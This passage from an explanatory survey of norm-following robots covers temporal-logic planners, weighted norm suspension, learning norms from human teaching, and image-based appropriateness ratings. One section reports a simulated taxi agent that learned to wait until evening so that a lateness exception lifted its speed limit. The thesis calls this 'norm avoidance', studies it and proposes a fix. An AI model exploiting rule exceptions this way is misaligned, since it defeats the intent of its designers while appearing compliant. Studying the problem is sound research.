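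Both approaches still require people to write the norms. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad concede that nobody can write rules for every situation by hand. Ribino and Lodato also separate norms from the programs that carry them out, but designers still supply the norms. Their example is a robot that apologises when it bumps into someone on its way to a post office. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray instead try to have the system learn norms by exploring on its own and imitating experts. It stores what it learns as logical constraints that people can read and that later experience can override.

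## Temporal-logic norms in planners and reinforcement learners

In the institution framework, a norm is a condition on what happens over time, and the planner searches for a course of events that meets it. This works best when actions have predictable results. If a wheel may slip or a visitor may walk away, the robot cannot fix the course of events in advance and needs a rule for what to do in each situation it might reach. Researchers have therefore combined norms with the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes.

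### States, labels and formulas

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Most versions also have a reward for each transition and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

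The states are only entries in a list, so the labelling function L connects them to norms by giving the set of propositions that are true in each state. In a reading room, L(s) = {library} if the robot is talking loudly and L(s) = {library, quiet} if it is silent.

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to these propositions:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next step |
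| F φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ is true until ψ is true |

"Whenever in the library, stay quiet" becomes G(library → quiet), and "do not leave until you have paid" becomes ¬leave U pay.

A program can check the first norm one moment at a time, but the second depends on what happened earlier. The planner therefore translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels at every step and records the relevant history in its state. For the second norm, it records only whether the robot has not yet paid, has paid, or has left without paying. The planner then pairs each state of the world with a state of the automaton, for example "in the doorway, not yet paid". Because each pair includes the relevant history, the planner can calculate which policy is most likely to satisfy the formula.

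### Putting a price on violations

When a robot cannot satisfy all its norms together, the probability of satisfying them all is zero under every policy, so that probability can't help the robot choose between policies. The problem is worse in standard deontic logic, where two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, combine temporal logic with Markov decision processes to manage such conflicts. Their agent may suspend a norm for a time, at a price. Each norm has a weight w, and at every step the agent either keeps the norm or suspends it. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays w. The total violation cost is:

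cost = Σ γᵗ · (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The agent follows the policy with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a visitor to a library asks a robot a question. The robot cannot whisper, the exit is three steps away, and γ is 0.9. It has two norms:

G(library → quiet), with weight 4

G ¬waiting, with weight 1

The second norm says that nobody should be waiting for an answer. The robot has three options:

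| Option | What it suspends | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer aloud at once | The quiet norm, for one step | 4 |
| Lead the visitor outside and answer there | The waiting norm, for three steps | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Never answer | The waiting norm, for ever | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |

The robot leads the visitor outside, much as the phone's owner took the call outside in Sarathy and colleagues' example. If the exit were six steps away, the walk would incur a penalty of 4.69 and the robot would answer aloud. The same two weights produce both decisions, so the designer does not have to write a separate rule for each building.

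In this scheme, the severity of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz doubt that this holds for real moral norms. A short insult may be worse than a long conversation that is slightly too loud.

They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and to prevent injury to people (40,000). When a puddle could damage the robot, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of 2.97. When there is broken glass on the floor, it vacuums up the glass even though this damages it, for a penalty of 200. Ignoring the glass for one step would carry an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 · 40,000 = 5,001, since the person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms.

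In the last scenario, the person is on the phone and the robot can warn them about the glass. It needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking. The cost of warning them and then leaving the glass where it is comes to:

5 · 0.99 · 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. Almost all of this total comes from the second term, the permanently dirty floor, which depends on the discount factor. With the same norms and weights but a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the formula gives 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep infinite sums finite, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

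### Inferring the weights from behaviour

A second paper by the same researchers, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), infers the weights from a demonstrator's behaviour. For any candidate weights, its program computes how strongly a norm-following agent would favour each action, compares this with what the demonstrator did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

They tested the program on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, should be in the top-left "good" cell as much as possible, and should stay out of the "bad" cell between the two. Its moves succeed 80% of the time. Its route depends on how much more the norm about the bad cell weighs than the norm about the good cell:

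| Behaviour | Ratio of weights (bad cell to good cell) | Actual weights (good, bad) | Inferred weights (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Ignores the good cell | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

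The inferred weights were always in the correct range, but behaviour reveals little more than the range. In the first row, the method weighted two equally important norms two to one. This makes no difference on this grid, but on a grid where the best route changed at a ratio of 0.8, the learner would take a different route from the demonstrator. This limits the method's main potential benefit, helping an agent deal with conflicts it has not seen before.

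In the last row, the learner also gave a weight of 0.066 to a norm against entering the good cell. The demonstrator had no such norm, and this error led the learner to choose wrong actions in some states. The demonstrator was a program that used the researchers' own planning algorithm, and people would be harder to learn from. The researchers also supplied the list of candidate norms, including two decoys.

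### A simulated driver with fewer norms at a time

The computing time of both algorithms grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be either kept or suspended at every step, so 20 norms allow more than a million combinations per step. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this makes their approach impractical on real systems.

Context can reduce the number of norm combinations a planner must handle. In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (2018), Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues cite the photograph experiments as evidence that different contexts activate different norms. They therefore compute a separate policy only for each combination of norms that can apply in the same place. As the robot moves, it checks which norms are active and looks up the matching policy. For each violation, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward.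 When norms conflict, the one with the highest priority takes precedence.

In one demonstration, a simulated car has to reach a goal by way of four highways with direction rules, speed limits and a stop sign. The car slows down on a highway with a low limit. In a hospital emergency, a norm with higher priority allows it to drive fast and ignore the stop sign.

They also compared computing times on randomly generated problems. With more than 20 norms, a model that included every norm at once did not fit in their computer's 128 GB of memory. The time for the separate policies grew much more slowly, as long as only a few norms could apply together. If all the norms could apply together, the method would offer no saving.

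With separate policies, the car also fails to plan for norms outside its current policy. In one run, it drove towards a highway whose direction rule was missing from its current policy, and then had to turn back. Two policies can even send the car back and forth between the same places forever. When the program detects repeated actions in the same state, it therefore switches to a policy that covers both sets of norms. Krishnamoorthy later combined the method with a model of context in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (2019), but again tested it in simulated environments.

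### Supervisors for agents that learn by trial and error

All these planners require known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner can work without them, but nothing makes it follow a norm unless its training rewards compliance or restricts its choices.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, builds on several earlier attempts to make reinforcement learners follow norms. In one of these, Neufeld and colleagues added a supervisor that removed illegal actions before the learner chose. Such a filter can let through a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. When every action is illegal, the learner has not been trained to pick the least bad one. Neufeld later gave the learner its own running estimate of future violations.

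Two other systems combine several points of view. Jiminy models stakeholders such as a user, a manufacturer and the police, and resolves their disagreements by formal argument before each action, which takes a lot of computation while the agent is in use. AJAR, which Alcaraz helped to develop, uses judges that score the learner's behaviour against moral values during training. It adds their scores to the task reward, so a large enough task reward can outweigh them.

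Alcaraz combines Neufeld's learner, Jiminy's stakeholders and AJAR's training loop in a system called π-NoCCHIO, which does not use temporal logic. The norms apply to the labels of each state the agent reaches, and the learning process accounts for long-term consequences.

The system distinguishes constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, from regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid. For example, a constitutive norm may classify leaving a shop with an unpaid item as stealing, and a regulative norm may then forbid stealing. Regulative norms are defeasible, meaning that exceptions can cancel them and other facts can cancel the exceptions.

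For example, one rule forbids vehicles from stopping on the road. The taxi company's model makes an exception for taxis picking someone up, but the police model cancels this exception when there is a parking space nearby. The program accepts an argument if every argument against it fails. There is no argument against the cancellation, so the exception fails and the rule applies. If the two models contradict each other directly, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders determines which model the program follows.

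During training, the agent receives a signal of −1 for each norm it violates, in addition to its ordinary reward. It learns two values for each action, the expected reward and the expected violations. Alcaraz illustrates the choice with a taxi whose customer is waiting on a city street near a parking space:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
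| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward, which is driving at 50 km/h. No reward can compensate for a violation, whereas in Tomic and colleagues' simulated shop, stealing could score better than doing nothing. However, the basic version of π-NoCCHIO treats all violations as equal, so an agent that had to choose between injuring someone once and stopping in the wrong place twice would injure the person. Alcaraz describes how to add weights or a ranking to prevent this.

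### The taxi that waited for the evening

Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated town, a ten-by-ten grid with three norms: don't drive on the pavement, don't speed and don't stop on the road. One passenger was waiting on the road and another at a parking space, where a pickup earned slightly less. After two million training steps, the agent avoided violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a norm.

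In a second version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. This time the agent earned the maximum reward, again without a violation, but in an unintended way. It learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast, because the speed limit did not apply to taxis that were running late, and a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late.

Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly to be allowed outside. The agent committed no violations, so a test that only counted violations would have missed the problem. Norm avoidance is a risk specific to defeasible norms, because only they have exceptions for an agent to exploit.

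To fix this, Alcaraz has the agent track who caused an exception. If the agent made the exception more likely through its own choice, ignoring the norm afterwards counts against it. He tested three variants in six very small worlds, including one where a tram stays too long at a stop and then speeds because it is late. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one world, while the three variants behaved correctly in four, five and all six. Alcaraz defined what counted as correct, and the worlds had no randomness. The variant that solved all six also requires knowing which states are goals.

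Two more versions of the town tested flexibility. In one, an operator could randomly reinstate the speed limit despite the exception, and the agent complied. In the other, driving over one pavement square saved a long detour. An agent allowed one violation took the shortcut, but the strict agent did not.

The thesis presents π-NoCCHIO as part of an "end-to-end pipeline" in which another component, ARIA, learns the exceptions to a norm from data once someone has identified the norm. Alcaraz tested ARIA separately, on standard classification datasets, and wrote the taxi's norms and exceptions by hand. The results therefore do not show whether an agent could follow exceptions learned by ARIA, including incorrect ones.

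The trained agent also needs further training to take on a new norm, which is a serious limitation when everyday norms change. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) instead let changing norms guide the planning.

### When a classifier supplies the labels

In all these simulations, the software knows the true state, so the labels are exact. A robot has to estimate the labels from sensor data. Its planner can still find the policy with the lowest violation cost, but it calculates that cost from the classifier's labels. If the robot in the library example mistook the reading room for a lobby, it would assign zero violation cost to answering aloud and would disturb the readers.

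Small error rates add up because a formula that begins with G has to hold at every step. If a classifier is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors tend to cluster because consecutive camera images look alike, so a robot may go for long periods without a mistake and then misclassify a room for as long as it stays there.

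Norms that depend on the past are especially vulnerable to wrong labels. A wrong label affects G(library → quiet) only while it lasts. For ¬leave U pay, a single false report of "paid" moves the automaton into the state "paid", where it remains even if every later label is correct. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent reinterprets its history at each step, but only to reconsider which norms it should have suspended, and it assumes the labels are correct.

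In π-NoCCHIO, wrong labels during training would teach the agent to misestimate its violations. Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or a language model could extract the facts from images or text, but the taxi agent got its facts directly from the simulated grid. He also recommends removing the stakeholder models after training to protect the stakeholders' private information. The deployed agent would then be unable to detect violations unless someone reconnected the models to investigate an accident.

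Incomplete information affected even the simulated taxi, which missed the last two points in the first town because it could not detect exactly when morning ended. The time of day determined whether the taxi was in service, and therefore whether it was allowed to stop on the road. The taxi stepped back and waited rather than risk a violation. It could respond this cautiously because it had trained with exact feedback about its violations.

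Kasenberg and Scheutz left partially observable environments to future work, as did Krishnamoorthy and colleagues. Engesser and Ciabattoni's conditions for when an agent can safely act on its beliefs address part of the problem, but a designer would still have to show that a robot's classifier errors meet those conditions.

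## Norms taught by instruction and feedback, and whose norms are taught

The planners and learners that use temporal logic start from norms and weights that a designer wrote. At Brown University, Bertram Malle, Vivienne Chi and others have studied how a robot could instead learn them from the people it will work with, who would teach it much as they teach a new colleague. So far their robots have existed only on a screen. Their work also raises the question of whether a robot should follow the norms people teach it.

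### A hospital robot and its teachers

Malle and colleagues illustrate their 2020 teaching methodology with a robot that assists nurses. Researchers collect the starting norms from the hospital's community, its manuals and nursing textbooks. These norms go into a table whose three dimensions are context, action and deontic force, which runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. Most cells stay empty because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts.

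The robot's own efficiency goes on the same scale. "Be efficient" could be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3. Suppose announcing oneself before entering a patient's room has a force of 0.7. A robot that walks straight in then incurs a penalty of 0.7, while one that stops to announce itself incurs at most 0.3 for the delay, so it stops. The robot is penalized for violations but not rewarded for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for prohibitions it isn't breaking, such as the one against crashing into objects.

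People then improve the table by playing a "Norm Learning Game". The teacher describes a starting point ("You are at the front desk") and a task, the robot proposes a plan, and the teacher corrects it. If the robot has misjudged the context, the teacher names the correct one. If it lacks a norm, the teacher adds it, for instance that the chief physician must approve pain medication. If it has given a norm the wrong force, the teacher says which of two actions matters more. A plain "no" would not identify the mistake, so the robot might change a correct norm when it had actually misjudged the context.

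The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because a robot can propose a forbidden action and learn that it is forbidden without anyone having to perform it. It is less useful for testing perception, because the teacher describes the starting context in words. Malle and colleagues had not tested the whole methodology when they published it, and the later studies examine parts of it.

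### "Do this" and "that was wrong"

A teacher can instruct a robot ("do this") or evaluate what it has done ("that was wrong"). An instruction carries more information than a criticism. If a robot has five possible actions and no preference among them, each has a probability of 20%. An instruction picks out one action, while a criticism rules out at most one and leaves the other four at 25% each. But by evaluating, a teacher can catch a mistake they would never have thought to warn against.

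Most people teach robots through both instruction and feedback. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could choose between instructing it and evaluating its proposals, and 89.5% did both. Their choices depended on the task's difficulty, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) adds changes in the teacher's trust to these influences. A learning algorithm that accepts only one kind of signal would therefore be unable to use some of the teaching that most people provide.

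Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built an algorithm that accepts both. Their simulated robot crosses a grid of 50 coloured cells to reach a goal and has to avoid cells of prohibited colours. It learns a reward value for each of five colours and derives from these its policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. When the teacher names the correct action, the program adjusts the colour values to make that action more likely. When the teacher gives the robot's own action a score f, the program adjusts them to reduce this quantity:

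loss = −f · log π(a|s)

A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. The program changes the value of a colour, so a correction in one cell also applies to every other cell of that colour.

When taught with both instruction and evaluation, the robot usually reached the goal and rarely broke a norm. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to increase success. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise, although the proportions made only a modest difference. All the teachers in this experiment were programs, although Hsiung and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot can learn from humans.

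What the teacher meant by a score mattered more. One teaching program scored each step by its long-term consequences, but the robot treated each score as a rating of that step alone. Robots that gave future rewards a lot of weight then reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that gave them little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher scored only the latest step and added a penalty for any immediate violation. With this teacher, robots that gave future rewards a lot of weight learned to reach the goal while breaking few norms. People could easily cause the same confusion. Someone who says "good" as a robot takes a shortcut through a forbidden room may be praising its progress, but the robot may learn that it can enter the room.

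*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* describes this kind of learning as treating a set of context-specific norms as a reward function. That fits poorly with the 2020 methodology, in which Malle and colleagues warned that an ordinary reward function does not separate a community's norms from someone's personal preferences. A low value for red cells would make the robot avoid them, but nobody could tell from the value whether red is forbidden or the teacher just dislikes it.

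### How teaching affects trust

A robot that learns norms from people will break some of them in front of its teachers. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested how people react by randomly assigning participants to teach a virtual robot in a healthcare setting or only supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Teachers lost less trust in the robot after its early mistakes than supervisors did. Teachers also came to trust it more on additional tasks, even when it learned slowly.

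The teachers took more credit for the robot's improvement than the supervisors did, though much of that credit was probably undeserved because the researchers controlled the robot's behaviour. Teaching may keep people patient with a clumsy robot, which is useful if the robot depends on their corrections. But the teachers' extra trust seems to have come from taking part rather than from better performance by the robot, and it extended to other tasks. A nurse who has trained a robot to deliver medication might therefore watch it too little when it does something new.

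The virtual robot also improved reliably, but real learners often don't. When people taught a physical robot to recognise objects over several sessions, they trusted it less if it forgot what it had learned. Forgetting a norm would probably annoy people at least as much, because someone has to put up with the violation as well as repeat the lesson.

### Norms in a behaviour tree

*What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) proposes using behaviour trees to make a taught norm change what the robot does. A behaviour tree divides a task into small steps, each of which reports success, failure or "still running". Two kinds of branch control the order of the steps. A sequence runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback tries its options in order and stops as soon as one succeeds.

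A simple tree for the nurses' robot, made up for illustration, could look like this:

- Sequence: deliver medication
  - Go to the patient's door
  - Fallback: announcement
    - Check whether the robot has already announced itself
    - Announce itself
  - Enter the room
  - Hand over the medication

When the robot arrives at the door, the check fails, so the fallback moves to its second option and the robot announces itself. The fallback then succeeds, so the sequence continues and the robot enters the room. If the robot had already announced itself, the check would succeed and the robot would go straight in. A prohibition can be a check that must succeed before an action, for instance that no doctor is examining the patient.

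The advantage is that the norm has its own branch, which a designer can read, remove or copy into the tree for another task. But this tree makes a courtesy an absolute condition, so if a broken loudspeaker prevents the announcement, the whole sequence fails and the patient gets no medication. The designer could add a third option to the fallback, such as calling a nurse, but would have to foresee the problem. With graded forces, the robot could instead compare how serious it would be to enter unannounced with how serious it would be not to deliver the medication. A basic behaviour tree has only the order of its branches and no place for such numerical weights. It also doesn't mark the announcement as a norm, so the robot couldn't explain how announcing itself differs from a technical step such as opening the door.

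### What people say about norms

A robot that learns norms from instruction depends on its teachers to say what they believe. Olson and Forbus, whose earlier system learned norms from English sentences, have since developed a formal theory of "normative testimony", statements such as "you should help others". The theory treats each statement only as evidence of what the speaker believes, because people sometimes say what their boss or friends want to hear.

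Their example is a visitor to a remote island. In the library, the visitor's friend Mary whispers that one doesn't have to wear shoes in public. Shoes could be optional or forbidden, so her remark counts as evidence for the pair {optional, impermissible}, or "omissible" in the theory's terms. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes, which suggests they are obligatory.

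To judge how reliable a speaker is, the hearer asks how often he or she would be sincere in the same situation. The visitor settles on 0.9 for Mary and 0.3 for the barista, who was under pressure. The rest of each total stays uncommitted. Multiplying the numbers gives four combinations:

| | Barista sincere (0.3) | Barista tells us nothing (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary sincere (0.9) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Omissible: 0.63 |
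| Mary tells us nothing (0.1) | Obligatory: 0.03 | No information: 0.07 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the other three values by their total, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. This gives 0.86 for omissible, 0.04 for obligatory and 0.10 for no information, so the interval for "one need not wear shoes" is [0.86, 0.96]. The theory attributes a norm to the islanders if the centre of the interval is at least 0.9, and here it is 0.91. The conclusion is fragile, because if the visitor had rated the barista at 0.4, the centre would be 0.89, which is too low to attribute the norm. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that they chose the threshold arbitrarily.

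In this theory, thinking about the same statement twice adds no evidence. The hearer never fully trusts any speaker, since a fully trusted speaker would cancel out everyone who disagreed. The theory can never yield the conclusion that an action is both obligatory and forbidden, whereas the 2017 intervals allowed strong support for both.

A robot would have trouble estimating reliability this way. It has no experience of hiding its opinions from a boss, so it cannot estimate how often it would be sincere in that position. Olson and Forbus call this a "cold start problem" and do not solve it. They have proved properties of the theory but have not tested it on real testimony.

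A second problem appears when a community is divided. Suppose 104 islanders say that shoes are obligatory and 100 say that they are forbidden, and the visitor gives every speaker a reliability of 0.5. Under Dempster's rule, each additional statement doubles the odds in its favour, so a lead of four gives odds of 16 to 1 and a belief of about 0.94. The visitor would conclude that the islanders consider shoes obligatory, although 49% of them said shoes were forbidden. The rule treats the speakers as witnesses to a single shared belief, which this community doesn't have. The 2017 update rule would leave the interval near 0.5 if the answers came in a mixed order, which describes such a community far better.

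Olson and Forbus intend the theory for finding out what people believe, which is a separate question from what a robot should do. They warn against using it to guide a robot's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

### Seven troubles with norm-compliant robots

Much research on norm learning assumes that a robot which follows a community's norms will do the community good. Two philosophers challenge this assumption with seven "troubles". They start from the premise that people follow norms because others expect them to, which doesn't make the norms good.

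Three of the problems concern who chooses the norms. "Norm biases" arise because people rarely notice that their own norms are local. A team in western Europe might build a receptionist robot that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, which would offend Muslim women who cover themselves for religious reasons. "Paternalism" occurs when the choosers impose what they think is good for others, such as by making a robot ignore any command that contains a swear word. Letting the users vote leads to the "tyranny of the majority". If 51% want a norm and 49% reject it, almost half of them will think the robot behaves wrongly. Larger majorities can also support bad norms, as most white Americans once did with racial segregation.

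Even a unanimous answer can be misleading. Under "pluralistic ignorance", people follow a norm they privately dislike because they believe everyone else supports it. Many college students have joined in binge drinking for this reason. A robot that learned from their behaviour, or from what they said in public, would adopt the norm and make it seem even more popular. "Paths of least resistance" are norms that people have openly rejected but keep following out of habit. A company's staff may sincerely believe in equal treatment and still recommend a male voice for the robot that gives orders and a female voice for the one that helps.

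The remaining two problems develop over time. Norms become outdated, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did in the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that updates its norms has to decide whether the first person to ignore one is breaking it or starting a new custom, which often becomes clear only afterwards. Robots can also change norms. Even a nursing robot with perfect manners could make it normal to leave care to machines. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their assistants, and some researchers report that such habits carry over into conversations with people.

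These arguments are based on research about people and on hypothetical robots, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. The two philosophers do not want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They recommend that developers include marginalised groups, ask people whether they endorse a norm or only follow it, and keep the robot's norms up to date.

### The letter and the spirit

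Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot has to learn the spirit of a norm, which requires common-sense inference in addition to learning from data. Examples and corrections mostly convey the letter. For example, a robot that has learned to whisper in libraries would follow the letter of the norm if it whispered a fire warning. To know that it should shout, it has to infer that the quiet is for the readers' benefit.

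Knowing a norm's purpose would also help a robot adapt when the norm becomes outdated. If a robot understood a handshake as a sign of friendliness, it could have switched to a wave during the pandemic without waiting for hundreds of corrections. But a robot can infer the wrong purpose. It might decide that a reading room that looks empty no longer needs quiet, and disturb someone behind a shelf. A norm can also be unacceptable even if the robot understands its purpose correctly. The purpose of segregation was as bad as its individual rules, and a robot that understood that purpose would have enforced segregation more thoroughly.

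### How advocates of norm learning can reply

One reply is to give sources different weights. This works best against pluralistic ignorance, because a hearer who discounts what people say under social pressure will rely more on what they say in private. Olson and Forbus mention the appeal of secret ballots here. Weighting helps much less against the tyranny of the majority, since the majority may be sincere and the designer who sets the weights may be acting paternalistically.

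Another reply is that explicit norms can be inspected, so someone could find and delete the receptionist robot's rule about uncovering faces before it offends anyone. But inspection helps only if the inspectors see the problem, and people who share the bias behind the rule will find nothing wrong with it.

The Brown researchers rely mainly on users to correct the robot. This is the most practical way to update outdated norms, because the people around the robot are likely to be the first to notice that customs have changed. But the robot can also learn the prejudices of whoever corrects it most often. In the island theory, too, one talkative person can currently outweigh many others, and Olson and Forbus are considering counting only each speaker's latest statement. Chi and Malle's results also raise the concern that people who have trained a robot may trust it too much to keep correcting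 it.

Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot in the Norm Learning Game could also point out inconsistencies in its teachers' feedback and ask about them, which might make people notice contradictions in their own norms. If a company's staff believe in equality but assign voices by gender, such a question could be more useful than another hundred ratings. Hsiung and colleagues likewise suggest that a robot that finds people in disagreement should ask them to resolve it. When they can't, someone has to decide whether the robot follows the majority, adapts to each person or avoids the action, because no learning rule can make that choice on its own.

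### Permissions for people and permissions for robots

Even a good norm that a community agrees on may apply only to people. In the photograph experiments, participants judged what a person in a given role, such as a waitress, should or may do. Nobody asked them about a robot in that role, so a robot that adopts their answers is following judgments made about people.

The clearest case is a public bathroom, where people may walk in and look around for a free sink. A survey would probably find strong support for both actions. But when a robot looks around, it captures images, which it may store or send elsewhere. This is closer to a person walking in with a running camera, which most people would consider forbidden. Pepper's experimenter ruled out capturing images there, but a robot that learned from data about people would have missed the distinction between a person looking around and a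 robot doing so.

Many human obligations, such as ordering something in a restaurant, make no sense for a robot. A robot may also need norms that people don't, such as showing when its camera is on or telling patients that it cannot handle an emergency.

Finding norms for robots is also hard because a norm is something a community both demands and follows. Most places have no established practice yet for most robots, so people can say what they would demand of a robot but not what robots normally do. Researchers could at least collect those demands by repeating the photograph experiments with a robot in the picture and a description of what its sensors record. The answers might change once people had lived with such a robot for a while, which is another reason to treat the first set of norms as provisional.

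## Predicting from images which robot actions are appropriate

In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) adapted the photograph experiment by showing people computer-generated pictures of a living room with a Pepper robot and asking how appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum, carry drinks or start a conversation. They then trained a neural network to predict the ratings. The network takes a description of the scene and returns a score for each action, without storing any norms. Later systems work from the image itself and cover other rooms.

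### Ratings of a robot in a living room

The dataset, MANNERS-DB, contains about 1,000 scenes. A program varied the number and positions of people, children and animals, the directions they faced, and whether music was playing. For each scene, about 15 people rated 16 robot actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate) and wrote down their reasons. Eight of the actions were within a circle around the robot, and eight were in the direction of an arrow.

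People rated most actions as more appropriate the farther the robot was from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying furniture. The exception was starting a conversation, which they rated highest at the closest distances and preferred when the robot and the nearest person faced each other. The preference for closeness surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people want a new robot to keep farther away. The difference may be because someone looking at a picture doesn't feel how close the robot is.

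Ratings of some actions depended much more on the scene than ratings of others. Differences between scenes explained about 32% of the variation in individual ratings for vacuuming within a circle, but only 4% for carrying cold food, so one person's rating of that action provides almost no information about the scene.

The networks received 29 numbers per scene, such as the distances to the three nearest people, directly from the simulator. An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error (which gives large errors extra weight) of 0.46 points on the five-point scale, and a Bayesian network had 0.48. When the researchers trained the networks on the 16 actions one at a time, the error rose to 0.97 for the ordinary network and 0.63 for the Bayesian one. The Bayesian network forgot less because its training makes smaller changes to weights with lower uncertainty.

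It also estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Each weight is a probability distribution, and for every prediction the program draws T = 100 sets of weights. Each set gives a score ŷₜ and an estimate σ̂ₜ² of how widely people's ratings vary:

Var(y) ≈ [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σ σ̂ₜ²

The part in square brackets measures how much the 100 scores differ, and they should differ a lot for unfamiliar scenes. The last term represents disagreement among raters. A robot could use the first to tell when it needs more examples and the second to tell when people are divided.

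The first term behaved as intended in the examples Tjomsland and colleagues show. It was higher for scenes without people or with music, each of which made up about a tenth of the dataset. The second term did not reveal any disagreement, which they attribute to high agreement among the raters. This explanation is doubtful, because *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) reports that human raters matched the majority verdict on whether an action was acceptable only about 74% of the time. The second term responded only after Tjomsland's team replaced most of the ratings with artificial ratings of 1 and 5.

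### Separating the room from the people

A crowded living room may mean a party, where a robot can serve food, but a crowded office may mean a meeting, which the robot would disturb. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Doğan and colleagues therefore train a network on six settings, one after another. They use synthetic images of the robot Pepper in 1,000 home scenes and 200 scenes from each of five office settings: two big offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. For each image, about three people rated how appropriate nine robot actions would be, and the network learns to predict their average ratings.

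The system, called EDD, processes each image in five steps:

1. A segmentation program finds the people, animals and robots, traces their outlines and draws a box around each.
2. To show only the surroundings, the system covers these boxes with a plain colour and adds ten decoy boxes, copied at random from the positions of boxes in images of the same setting.
3. To show only the social agents, it keeps what lies inside their outlines and blanks out everything else.
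4. Two image encoders, one for each view, each produce a list of 1,280 numbers.
5. A final set of layers, the regression head, turns the combined 2,560 numbers into nine scores.

The ten decoy patches make the first encoder rely more on furniture and layout. Without them, it could use the covered patches to estimate how many agents were present and where they stood.

For the t-th setting, training minimises the mean squared error:

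L_t(θ) = (1/|K_t|) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − y‖², summed over all (x, y) in K_t

Here f_θ(x) is the list of nine predicted scores for image x, y is the list of average human ratings, and K_t is the set of training examples. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one point. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally, so training gives no extra weight to rating an offensive action too highly.

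K_t contains equal numbers of new examples and examples replayed from earlier settings. The replayed examples keep the network from forgetting those settings. The memory holds only 60 images, divided equally among the settings, so when the network reaches the sixth setting, it has about 12 images left from each of the previous five.

Storing images could be a privacy problem in real homes. In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) proposed FedLGR, a method that generates artificial image features for replay, much as Pepper's room learner did. Several simulated robots share the layers that process images, while each robot keeps its own layers for predicting the ratings.

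### How much the separation helps

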